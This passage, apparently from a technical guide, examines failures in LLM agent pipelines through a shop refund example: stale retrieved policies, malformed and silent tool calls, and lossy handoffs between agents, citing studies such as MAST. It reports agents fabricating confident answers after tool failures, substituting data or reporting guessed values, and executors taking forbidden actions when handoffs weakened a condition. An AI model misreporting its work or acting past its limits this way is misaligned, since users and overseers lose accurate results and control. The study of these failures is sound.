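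Across Luna and six open-weight configurations given identical search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Part of that gap may arise because weaker models read less. A more controlled comparison used 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page among the results, and none when the page was already in its prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16 when it had to find the page.

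### A superseded refund rule

Suppose nobody had marked the old document as withdrawn when the shop extended its returns period from 14 to 30 days in January. A customer asks on day 20 to return a kettle. The two policies have almost the same wording, so their similarity scores are almost equal, and the old one happens to rank first. The pipeline keeps it and cuts the new one. The planner reads "within 14 days", correctly calculates that the deadline has passed, and refuses the return. The checker reads the same passage and approves the refusal.

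When the retriever's specification was to return only current documents, this was a component fault. Here its specification is to return the most similar passages, and it did. The planner also did its job, which is to apply the policy it receives. The failure is an interface mismatch, because the retriever's output still needs to be checked for rules that are no longer in force, but the planner treats it as if those rules had already been removed. This failure belongs under "late or stale" on the interface worksheet.

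A better planner might not help much when a retrieved document is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and added one genuine but outdated document. With neutral wording, the document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the models were instructed to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

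The shop is in a worse position than those models for two reasons. The planner's training didn't cover this shop's current policy, so nothing in it contradicts the old passage. The shop also has good reason to instruct the planner to follow the documents, because it might otherwise apply another retailer's rules. An old passage can even be worse than none. *HoH* (2025) found that models given only outdated passages often produced confident misinformation, whereas models given nothing relevant were more likely to express uncertainty.

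### Sufficiency checks, abstention and dates

One remedy is to check, before the planner answers, whether the passages contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied that definition and matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The models in the study are now old, but the results show why such a check is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is legitimate, since retrieval supplies answers, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

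Blocking every question with insufficient context would lose some correct answers, because the models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. A shop might still prefer to send every insufficient case to staff, since a lucky guess about a refund has little value.

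The check would not catch the 14-day rule, because a plausible answer only has to follow from the passages, and Joren and colleagues explicitly allow it to be false. If both policies reached the prompt, the contradiction might make the context insufficient, but in the kettle case the pipeline had cut the new policy.

Telling the model to abstain when it has doubts has a similar problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one, and found that prompting them to abstain failed. A superseded rule is much like those passages, since only the number of days is wrong.

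Attaching sources helps if a person or program reads them. In one test by Walters and colleagues, the cited page contradicted the answer for 27 of 33 citations on outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 on current answers. A program that compared each answer with its cited page could catch many such errors. It would still pass the kettle refusal because the old policy does specify 14 days.

Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone do little to stop models from relying on outdated guidance. They showed models the same old guidance with two different question dates, one before the guidance lapsed and one after, and the models barely changed their answers. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

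Ahmed and colleagues also tried a reranker that favours recent documents. It cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates, the reduction was small, and wrong dates could push the outdated document up the ranking.

An older rule is sometimes the right one. Suppose a new 30-day return policy covers only orders placed from 10 January, and a customer returns a kettle ordered on the 5th. The old rule still governs that return, so a retriever that hides old documents will supply the wrong policy. Each passage needs a line saying which orders it covers, and the planner needs the order date. Ordinary code could compare the two before the search starts, as long as the shop records an end date whenever a policy changes.

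## What goes wrong between the model and its tools?

Once the planner has the right policy, it still has to move £40 out of the shop's account. A language model only produces text, so the surrounding software, which engineers usually call the harness, has to turn that text into a payment and then the outcome back into text.

### The steps of a tool call

The table follows one refund through the payments tool.

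| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The harness puts the tool's name, its schema and a description in English into the prompt | The payments company changes the tool but not the description |
| Choice | The planner picks a tool | It picks the one that issues store credit |
| Arguments | The planner writes the call as text, with an order number and an amount | It copies the wrong order number from the context |
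| Schema check | The harness finds the call in the planner's text and compares it with the schema | The harness overlooks a call in an unfamiliar format |
| Execution | The tool carries out the request | The bank's system is down |
| Result | The tool returns a message, and the harness adds it to the context | The harness cuts a long message short |
| Reading | The planner interprets the message and decides what to do next | It takes the first page of past refunds for the whole list |

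Finding the call in the planner's text can be hard because models write calls in different formats. Some wrap the call in tags, some write plain JSON (a text format made of named fields), and others write something like a line of program code. Red Hat, a company that sells software for running models, describes what can happen when a parser built for one format receives another. The parser may miss the call, so the tool never runs. It may look for a field called "arguments" when the model has written "parameters", and run the tool with empty values. If the model requests three calls at once, the parser may run one and drop the other two. These failures can happen without raising an error. Red Hat offers no measurements and has a product to sell, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means the shop could break a working pipeline just by updating the planner's model.

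The two directions of a tool call also differ in how strict the receiver is. The planner could write "£40", "40.00" or "forty pounds", and a person would understand all three, but the tool is strictly typed and accepts only a whole number. The tool's result goes back to a language model, which will accept almost any text. Errors in the planner's call therefore have a fair chance of being rejected, while errors in the tool's result can easily get through.

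### What developers report

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, by Shah, Morovati and colleagues, draws on 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 public Python repositories, including the agent frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and Haystack. The researchers sampled 385 faults, keeping the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications as in the full collection. Two of them read the sampled reports in batches of 25 and labelled faults, symptoms and root causes.

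The 34 fault types fall into four groups. Infrastructure was the largest with 155 faults, followed by the agent's reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), and tools and integration (62). Only 11 were tool invocation faults in the narrow sense. This count understates the problems with passing data between components, because the context and memory group includes 59 faults in which software parsed, checked or converted an input wrongly. The root causes span these groups.

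| Root cause | Faults | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatches | 101 | 28.0% | Components assume different data formats |
| Dependency drift | 79 | 21.9% | An outside library changes, and the code that relies on it does not |
| State management complexity | 51 | 14.1% | Components handle the agent's stored state inconsistently |
| Model interface instability | 42 | 11.6% | A model provider changes its request or response format |
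| Error propagation failures | 29 | 8.0% | An error loses its details on the way to whoever must handle it |
| Configuration ambiguity | 15 | 4.2% | Components interpret the same setting differently |
| External API instability | 12 | 3.3% | An outside service changes how programs must call it |
| Architectural coupling | 10 | 2.8% | A change inside one component breaks another |
| Resource limit violations | 7 | 1.9% | Data exceed a limit on size, memory or requests |
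| Credential misconfiguration | 5 | 1.4% | A key is missing or invalid |
| Concurrency issues | 5 | 1.4% | Parallel operations interfere with each other |
| Documentation drift | 5 | 1.4% | The instructions describe an older version |

The counts add up to 361, and the percentages are shares of that number, not of 385.

In a typical schema mismatch, a Haystack function returned nothing, and the next component crashed because it needed a pair of values. Dependency drift is often more mundane. CrewAI, for example, failed to install on Windows because it relied on a library that doesn't support Windows. A team with a running pipeline may not encounter this kind of fault until it upgrades something.

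Shah and colleagues also searched for labels that tend to occur together. They scored each association rule by its confidence:

confidence(X → Y) = faults with both X and Y / faults with X

The strongest rule links failed installations to dependency drift, which was the root cause in 26 of 28 cases (confidence 0.93). State management caused half of the 24 anomalies in agent behaviour, and failures to pass errors on properly caused 19 of the 45 unhandled exceptions.

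Some of the rules are close to true by definition, such as the one linking defects in drawing the user interface to user interface errors (0.77). The weaker rules are more informative. Faults in executing an agent's step coincided with a runtime error 42% of the time, and faults in calling the model did so 36% of the time. A developer who sees a runtime error therefore can't tell from the error alone which kind of fault to repair. Each of the ten rules in the published tables is based on 10 to 28 faults, and the researchers treat the rules as patterns of co-occurrence, not as proof of cause.

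Finally, 145 developers rated how relevant each fault type was to their work, giving a mean of 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of them said the list broadly matched their experience. In their comments, developers identified five gaps in the list: output that is well formed but wrong, poor coordination between agents, workflows stuck waiting for human approval, too little visibility into intermediate steps, and agents that keep calling tools after finishing the task.

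That first gap probably reflects where the data came from. A fault enters a set of closed issues only if somebody notices and reports it, and a refund of 40 pence doesn't cause a crash that somebody would notice. The 28.0% is a share of the faults that developers noticed in public code, most of it framework code, so it doesn't estimate how often a deployed agent's tool calls fail. The names of the causes are also not enough to sort them into component faults, interface mismatches and emergent failures.

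### Faults in tool servers

Many pipelines now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool's owner writes an MCP server, which lists the tool and its schema, runs the calls, and returns the results. The payments company could write one server, and any agent application that supports the protocol could connect to it.

Mismatches still occur when components share a message format. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, analysed 407 issues from projects that provide MCP servers. About 32% of their labels concerned the connection between the server and its tools, 29% the connection between the server and the application that hosts the model, and 27% the server's own setup. Fourteen issues involved inputs that did not match a tool's declared parameters. In five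 others, the tool logged an operation as successful although the operation did not have the intended effect.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, labelled 833 fault reports. Tool faults were the largest category at 23.0%, and data and schema faults came next at 17.6%. Their examples show how differently such faults can surface:

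- One server returned a result without some required fields, and the schema check rejected it.
- A model service returned an empty value where the schema allowed one, and the next program failed because it assumed there would be text.
- A tool for reading notebooks returned source code with one character per line, which was valid JSON but hardly readable.
- A note-keeping server returned nothing for a relation spelled with an underscore, although it held matching notes under the spelling with a hyphen.

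The last case is the most worrying because an empty result looks like a normal answer, so the agent has good reason to conclude that no notes exist. Owotogbe and colleagues also found servers that reported success after the underlying tool had failed.

Public bug reports may well undercount problems with returned results. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, only 18 issues concerned the handling of tool responses, yet 66.67% of the surveyed practitioners had encountered that fault, more than had encountered any other. A single encounter was enough to be counted, so the survey doesn't show that this fault is the most frequent. Both studies examine faults in the server's code, so they don't show what the model does with a bad result.

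### Malformed calls and wrong tools

Traces of whole runs are better evidence of what goes wrong on the model's side. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 of them by hand, from three models that each ran ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved files, text extraction, spreadsheets and databases. Without extended reasoning, Granite 4 Small scored 58.5% on the full benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick 74.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 92.2%.

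Granite 4 Small, the weakest of the three, had the most trouble with the format of its calls. In one run, it left out a closing brace while trying to create a directory. The harness returned an error with an instruction to send valid JSON, but the model failed on 19 more attempts, sometimes repeating the call unchanged. On a task that required two lines from a file, it failed 6 of 30 runs, each time because it could not correct a rejected call. It recovered in two other runs.

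Llama 4 Maverick often requested several tools at once, which the harness did not allow. The prompt should have mentioned this limit, but a software patch had accidentally removed the line. The model usually adapted within a few rounds of seeing the error message, so the mismatch did little harm. Roig's task-by-task account of DeepSeek V3.1 lists no failure caused by a malformed call.

Choosing the wrong tool did more damage. Given a file of customer records, Granite read the figures and estimated totals and averages instead of running a program to compute them, and it failed all 30 runs. On a harder version of the task, it first tried to open the files with a database tool in 28 of 30 runs. These calls can be well formed, so a schema check doesn't detect the wrong choice of tool.

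All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Malformed calls still appear in the 2026 literature, such as the rejected search queries from Tongyi DeepResearch in Liu and Zhu's tests. But that model is also from 2025, so neither study shows how often the strongest models of 2026 make such errors. A better model may not be enough to prevent them, because calls must also suit the harness.

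### Failures that look like success

A rejected call is a loud failure because the planner receives an error and can correct the call or report the problem. In a silent failure, the planner receives what looks like an ordinary result. For example, a service can return status code 200, the web's standard code for success, with an incomplete list, an amount in a different currency, or last week's price.

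*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers inserted faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Models with extended reasoning noticed fewer faults than those without it.

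Agents that miss a fault can then invent an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, rising to 38% when the tool returned partial data. When the tool denied a request outright, agents mostly reported the failure. The fabrications began when the agent accepted faulty data the first time it received it, before retrying anything.

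*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar range, with agents inventing a value or an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of the difference depended on whether the response's envelope, the part around the content that carries its status, marked the call as failed. Agents that received a clear failure signal reported it honestly. None of the nine production prompts that the researchers audited included instructions for handling a tool failure.

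Partial data are especially troublesome because they can cause errors even when each layer behaves reasonably. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, describes how a minor limitation in a tool becomes a serious error when an agent treats incomplete output as complete evidence. Suppose the bank lists past refunds ten to a page, and the payments tool passes on only the first page. If the kettle's refund is on page two, the planner finds no record of it and issues another.

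### Why a valid schema does not guarantee a shared meaning

A schema can require that an amount is present, that it is a whole number and that it lies below some limit. It cannot establish that the number refers to what the sender had in mind. Roig's traces contain several calls that were valid in form and wrong in meaning:

| Request | What the model did | Why nothing rejected it |
|---|---|---|
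| Count the orders above a given value | Compared the value with order numbers instead of order amounts | Both columns hold numbers |
| Total the sales for "South" | Included other regions with "South" in their names | Every region it used existed |
| Report figures for one region | Guessed the code "SW", received 0 and reported it | A search may legitimately find nothing |
| Report figures for a company missing from the database | Substituted a company with a similar name | The substitute was a real company |

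Designers can write some of a value's meaning into the schema. If the database tool accepted only region codes from a fixed list, "SW" would cause an error instead of returning zero. The list would not help with "South", because the other regions' codes are valid too. Likewise, renaming the refund field "amount_in_pence" makes the planner less likely to send 40 for a £40 refund, but if it does, the call still passes validation.

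Rewording a tool's English description can change how the planner uses the tool, because the planner works that out partly from the description. Conventional software mostly doesn't have this problem, since an ordinary program ignores the documentation when it runs. Suppose the payments company shortens "refunds one item, amount in pence" to "refunds one item". The planner may start sending amounts in pounds, even though automatic comparisons of the tool's schema and code show no change.

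### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Malformed calls have the most direct remedy. A model writes its output one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and software can block every token that would break the schema, so a completed call always has its closing brace. This claim is based more on how the method works than on measured results in pipelines. The method also controls only the form of the call, and it might hide missing information. If the schema requires an order number and the planner doesn't have one, the constraint pushes the planner to write something that looks like an order number.

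A contract test sends a tool a set of agreed requests and checks that the responses are still what the caller relies on. Engineers run it whenever either side of the interface changes. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest deriving such tests from their list of faults, for example by checking that a timeout produces a proper error. Taraghi and colleagues recommend testing the size, format and error messages of responses. Neither study measured how many faults the tests would prevent.

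A useful test for the shop would be to request a £40 refund on a dummy account and check how much money arrives. A test that checks only the format would pass even if only 40 pence arrived. Testing the tool alone would also miss errors caused by the shortened description, so the shop should run some tests through the planner, several times each because the planner's calls can vary.

The studies of silent failure make a good case for clear error signals. If agents handle reported failures fairly well and unreported ones badly, the easiest improvement is to report more of them. Owotogbe and colleagues advise server developers to validate inputs before running a tool and to report its failures through the protocol's own error fields. This only works for failures the tool can detect, so it would not catch a 40 pence payment that the tool made as requested.

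Checking results in the harness can catch some of the remaining failures. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied silent failures in 15 real services and tested a system called SilentGuard. It checks every tool result against invariants, which are conditions that every correct result must meet, and re-checks a failed result once. For example, a refund result should show the same order, amount and currency as the approved decision.

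When a suspect result carried a warning, the agents often mentioned it and lowered their stated confidence, but tended to give a number anyway. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Only enforcement by the harness was reliable across models. In the shop, the harness would block the reply to the customer when the amounts differ, regardless of how the planner responds to the warning.

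Prompting had mixed results in other studies too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, asking agents to check each result did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values. But Roig reports that DeepSeek V3.1's average success rate rose from 52.92% to 87.50% when it was told to inspect the database's structure first and to answer 0 if a company was missing. Roig's prompt may have worked better because it described a specific situation and the right response to it, whereas a general request to check leaves the agent to work out what a wrong value would look like.

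Retries help with temporary faults that the tool reports, such as a bank system that is briefly down. They do little when a model sends the same broken call 20 times, and an agent has no reason to retry if it doesn't know the call failed. When retrying a refund, the harness must include the fixed transaction number from the payments worksheet, or it may pay the customer twice. The planner can't tell from a timeout whether the money has been sent, so the harness should look up that number before it sends the request again.

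## What goes wrong when one agent hands work to another?

A payments tool's schema rejects at least some bad calls, but an agent that takes over work from another agent often receives only a few paragraphs of English, and it will try to act on whatever they contain.

Suppose the shop moves the payment work to a second agent, the refund agent. The planner still reads the complaint and the policy and decides what the shop owes. It then writes a note, which the refund agent works from without seeing the rest of the case. This transfer of a task with its context is called a handoff.

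### What a handoff has to carry

| Content | In the kettle case | What the planner writes | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Refund the £40 kettle but not the toaster on the same order | "Customer wants a refund on this order" | Refunds both items |
| Constraint | Pay nothing until the customer sends a photo of the leak | "Photo still to come" | Pays at once |
| State | Staff have already refunded the postage | "Postage discussed with staff" | Refunds the postage again |
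| What agents have tried | A payment failed because the customer's card had expired | Nothing | Tries the same card |
| When to stop | Pass the case to staff after two failed payments | "Make sure the customer gets the money" | Keeps trying |

The planner's note is accurate, but "photo still to come" is clear only with the planner's context, which shows that the missing photo blocks the payment. The refund agent can't determine from the note whether the phrase is a condition for payment or just a status update.

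Some gaps come from assumptions the writer makes without identifying them. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Isotopes AI, describes two agents working in parallel on a company's accounts. One assumes the financial year ends in December and the other assumes March. The agent that combines their work receives conflicting figures with nothing to explain the conflict.

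Omissions are hard to count because a trace rarely shows what an agent knew and left out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted some of them in a system where one agent, the orchestrator, delegates the coding of an application to another. The orchestrator writes its instructions in two free-text fields, "task" and "context", with only general advice on what to put in them. The study recorded a handoff loss when the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Such losses occurred in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) and were concentrated in compliance review. Compliance builds with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others, though the harder builds may have had more details to pass on. The 9.9% is a lower bound because the study counted a detail that arrived after the code was written as the coding agent's error.

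A constraint can also reach the next agent but no longer restrict what it does. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate executor chose an action without access to the full policy.

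When the handoff carried the condition over directly, the executor never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the condition for somebody else to deal with, the condition was weakened in 76.7% of handoffs, and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8% of episodes. Several rounds of summarising weakened the condition more often (97.2% of handoffs) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%). In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor sent the document.

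The rates of forbidden action partly reflect the experiment's design, because the executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and overlook mere caveats. When Sun and colleagues instead prompted it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% on one set of damaged handoffs. The handoffs were still just as damaged, so a team that looked only at final actions would have missed the problem.

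### What MAST recorded

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the most widely cited list of failures in multi-agent systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The third version of the paper, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One.

The researchers built the list with grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which the categories come out of the material instead of preceding it. Expert annotators read 150 traces, named the failures they found, and merged or split the names as they read more. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

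κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

People could not read 1,642 traces that carefully, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled them with the help of some worked examples. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is more informative because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so an annotator who marked failures at random, at the usual rates, would already agree about 74% of the time. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

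| Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
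| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and does not share it | 0.85% |
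| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its reasoning calls for | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

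The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, so they add up to 100%, apart from rounding. One run can contain several failures, so step repetition's 15.7% share does not necessarily mean that it affected 15.7% of runs. The category names also don't reliably show where a failure began. For example, reasoning-action mismatch is the largest mode under "inter-agent misalignment", but it can occur in a single agent working alone.

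Information withholding has the smallest share, possibly because traces rarely show that an agent had the missing fact. *AppSci-Bench* could look for a specific field name, whereas an annotator reading thousands of lines of dialogue has to notice that something is missing. The two figures also measure different things, since one is a share of failures and the other a share of builds.

The traces come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, along with Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so the shares describe older models. Some papers still quote shares from an even earlier version with about 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses that version's figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the larger set of traces but reports that 79% of failures come from specification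 and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". The 79% matches the sum of the first two older shares. MAST doesn't support the contrast with model limitations, because a label such as "step repetition" describes what an agent did, not whether a better model would have done it too.

The shares also depend on how the agents work together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied systems in which agents debate an answer and found coordination failures in 1,702 traces. In 1,379 of those, a moderator or similar step chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse. MAST has no separate mode for these failures.

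*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out a different gap. In the systems behind MAST, agents shared an orchestrator and workspace, but agents can also act for different people or companies and keep their information private. Such agents fail in ways that MAST does not cover, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability they need. The shop would face these failures if its refund agent had to deal with a courier company's agent.

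### The phone agent and the username

Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with a run in which a supervisor agent delegates a task to a phone agent. The phone agent has to log in to an account using a phone number as the username. The supervisor supplies a username in the wrong format, and the login fails. The phone agent reports the failure but never tells the supervisor that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask, and it gives up on the task after more failed attempts.

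An interface worksheet for this system would have a row for a missing field in the phone agent's reply.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interface | Phone agent to supervisor, login result |
| Failure mode | Missing |
| Example | The reply reports a failed login but leaves out the required username format |
| Local effect | The supervisor cannot correct the username |
| System effect | The agents repeat the login and abandon the task |
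| Detection | Repeated login errors in the trace |
| Action | Ordinary code attaches the username format to every login error |

The row for the opposite direction, in which the supervisor sends a wrong username, is less useful. An analyst might mark that failure as handled because the login service already rejects wrong usernames, and miss the problem that arises when the rejection reaches an agent that can't act on it.

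An analyst could still fill in the "missing" row without thinking of usernames, for example by writing that the whole reply might get lost. The two-column list of assumptions is more reliable because it would put the supervisor's definition of a username next to the login service's. Even so, the example is easy to analyse in hindsight.

The phone agent misjudged what the supervisor needed to know, and the repair doesn't rely on that judgement. Telling the supervisor to ask for clarification after a failed login might also have worked, but the supervisor would have to recognise that information was missing, and "fail to ask for clarification" is eight times as common in MAST as withholding.

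### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better design could prevent some of these failures. They used ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a small software company, such as the chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer. Its reviewers checked the code but not whether it did what the user wanted. For example, a chess program that did not enforce the rules of chess could pass review because it compiled.

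With the same model, clearer role instructions improved results by 9.4 percentage points, and a check against the high-level goal improved them by 15.6 points. The test had only 32 programming tasks, so these gains amount to about three and five tasks.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ChatDev | 25.0% | 8 |
| Clearer roles | 34.4% | 11 |
| Check against the goal | 40.6% | 13 |

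A gain of five tasks out of 32 is encouraging but very uncertain. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +38 percentage points.

It is also unclear what produced the larger gain. The body of the paper attributes it to the added check against the goal, but an appendix also describes a change to the order of work. The agents repeat the review until the chief technology officer agent confirms that they have dealt with every comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. Extra rounds could help by themselves, since they give the programmer more attempts. Even with the larger gain, most of the 32 tasks still failed.

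### Whether standard message formats help

Standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A) let agents from different suppliers exchange messages, roughly as MCP lets agents connect to tools. Cemri and colleagues argue that such standards will not fix inter-agent misalignment, because the deeper problem is that agents misjudge what other agents need to know.

The evidence they give for this is indirect. They observed the failures among agents that belonged to the same framework and communicated in natural language, so an unfamiliar format was not the cause. But they did not run the same tasks with and without a standard format, so their evidence doesn't show what difference one would have made. Their table of remedies also includes standard communication protocols. That is consistent with their claim if standard formats help a little but are not enough, though the paper does not say so.

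The argument is clearly right for the phone agent. It could have sent "login failed" to the supervisor in a perfectly formed standard message and still left out the username format. A standard like A2A specifies how to package a message, but the agent that writes the message still decides its content.

A format can also require particular content. Sun and colleagues describe a blocking condition with four fields: whether it stops the action, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what the next agent may do in the meantime. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, restored the four fields, and replayed the handoffs through two executors. The executors recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

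Most of the reduction in forbidden actions came from the field that marks the action as stopped. In a related test, adding that field alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet prerequisite left them at 73.4%. The executors had been told to obey explicit stops, so such a large effect is unsurprising. The finding is still useful for the shop, whose planner could write "Payment blocked: yes" above "photo still to come".

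The restored fields were always correct because the researchers copied them from the original record. In a working pipeline, an agent has to fill them in. When a model compressed handoffs while following the schema, 27.8% of them still lost the force of the condition, although none of these led to a forbidden action.

Fixed fields made less difference in coding, where the next agent can learn much from the work itself. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The first agent was always Qwen3.6-27B. At each of 181 interruption points, a second agent took over the same half-changed code with either no history, the full trace, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fields such as changed files, test results and uncertainties. The table gives the median number of actions and observations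 the second agent needed, followed by the share of tasks it solved.

| Second agent | Code only | Full trace | Free-form summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99; 46.4% | 41; 52.5% | 53; 51.4% | 55; 50.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49; 42.5% | 21; 49.2% | 33; 44.2% | 39; 43.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175; 34.3% | 73; 49.2% | 123; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% |

Receiving any history from the previous agent saved the next one a lot of work. Structured notes did no better overall than a free-form summary, and neither matched the full trace. Agents without the history struggled most when they took over just after a failed test and a first attempt at a repair. They could see the attempted repair in the code but not the failure that prompted it (the "what agents have tried" row of the handoff table).

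The second agent could open the files and run the tests again, so a poor note mostly slowed it down. The refund agent can't find a condition that exists only in the planner's context, so a fixed field for blocking conditions is probably more useful to the shop than these results suggest.

*MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, cites MAST's findings on lost information and lets agents hand over only documents with a predefined schema. A human engineer approves both the problem specification and the plan. The agent that carries out the plan doesn't see the problem specification again, so if the planning agent drops a requirement, the engineer's approval of the plan is the last chance to catch it.

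### Whether better models help

Cemri and colleagues also argue that better models will not be enough. Their ChatDev results support a slightly different claim, that a better design can help even with the same model. Testing their argument would require changing the model while keeping the handoff the same.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Agents that knew nothing about a game's rules usually failed, but those given a correct 300-character statement of the rules nearly always did well, so a short note could in principle contain everything an agent needed.

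In the "memory" condition, one agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the "relay" condition, eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Every new round changed the layout and starting values, so only the rules were worth passing on. The score was the number of milestones reached, from 0 to 5, averaged over the last four rounds. Liu measured how much of the learning the notes failed to pass on:

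share lost = (memory score − relay score) / (memory score − score with no information)

| Model | Relay score | Memory score | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

Better models help. Astra scored higher with a chain of short notes than any of the four weaker models did with full memory. But every model lost points at the handoffs. Astra and Sol lost few in games they could work out within two rounds, and more in harder games, where an agent has to compare several rounds to see a rule. The weaker models lost little in some of those harder games because they had learned little to pass on. A team that upgrades its model and then gives it harder cases could therefore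 still have a handoff problem.

Two further conditions show where the loss arises. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds instead of a note. In the other, the agent still received a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record. On the ten games where Sol lost most, the average scores were:

| What the next agent receives | Sol's score |
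|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
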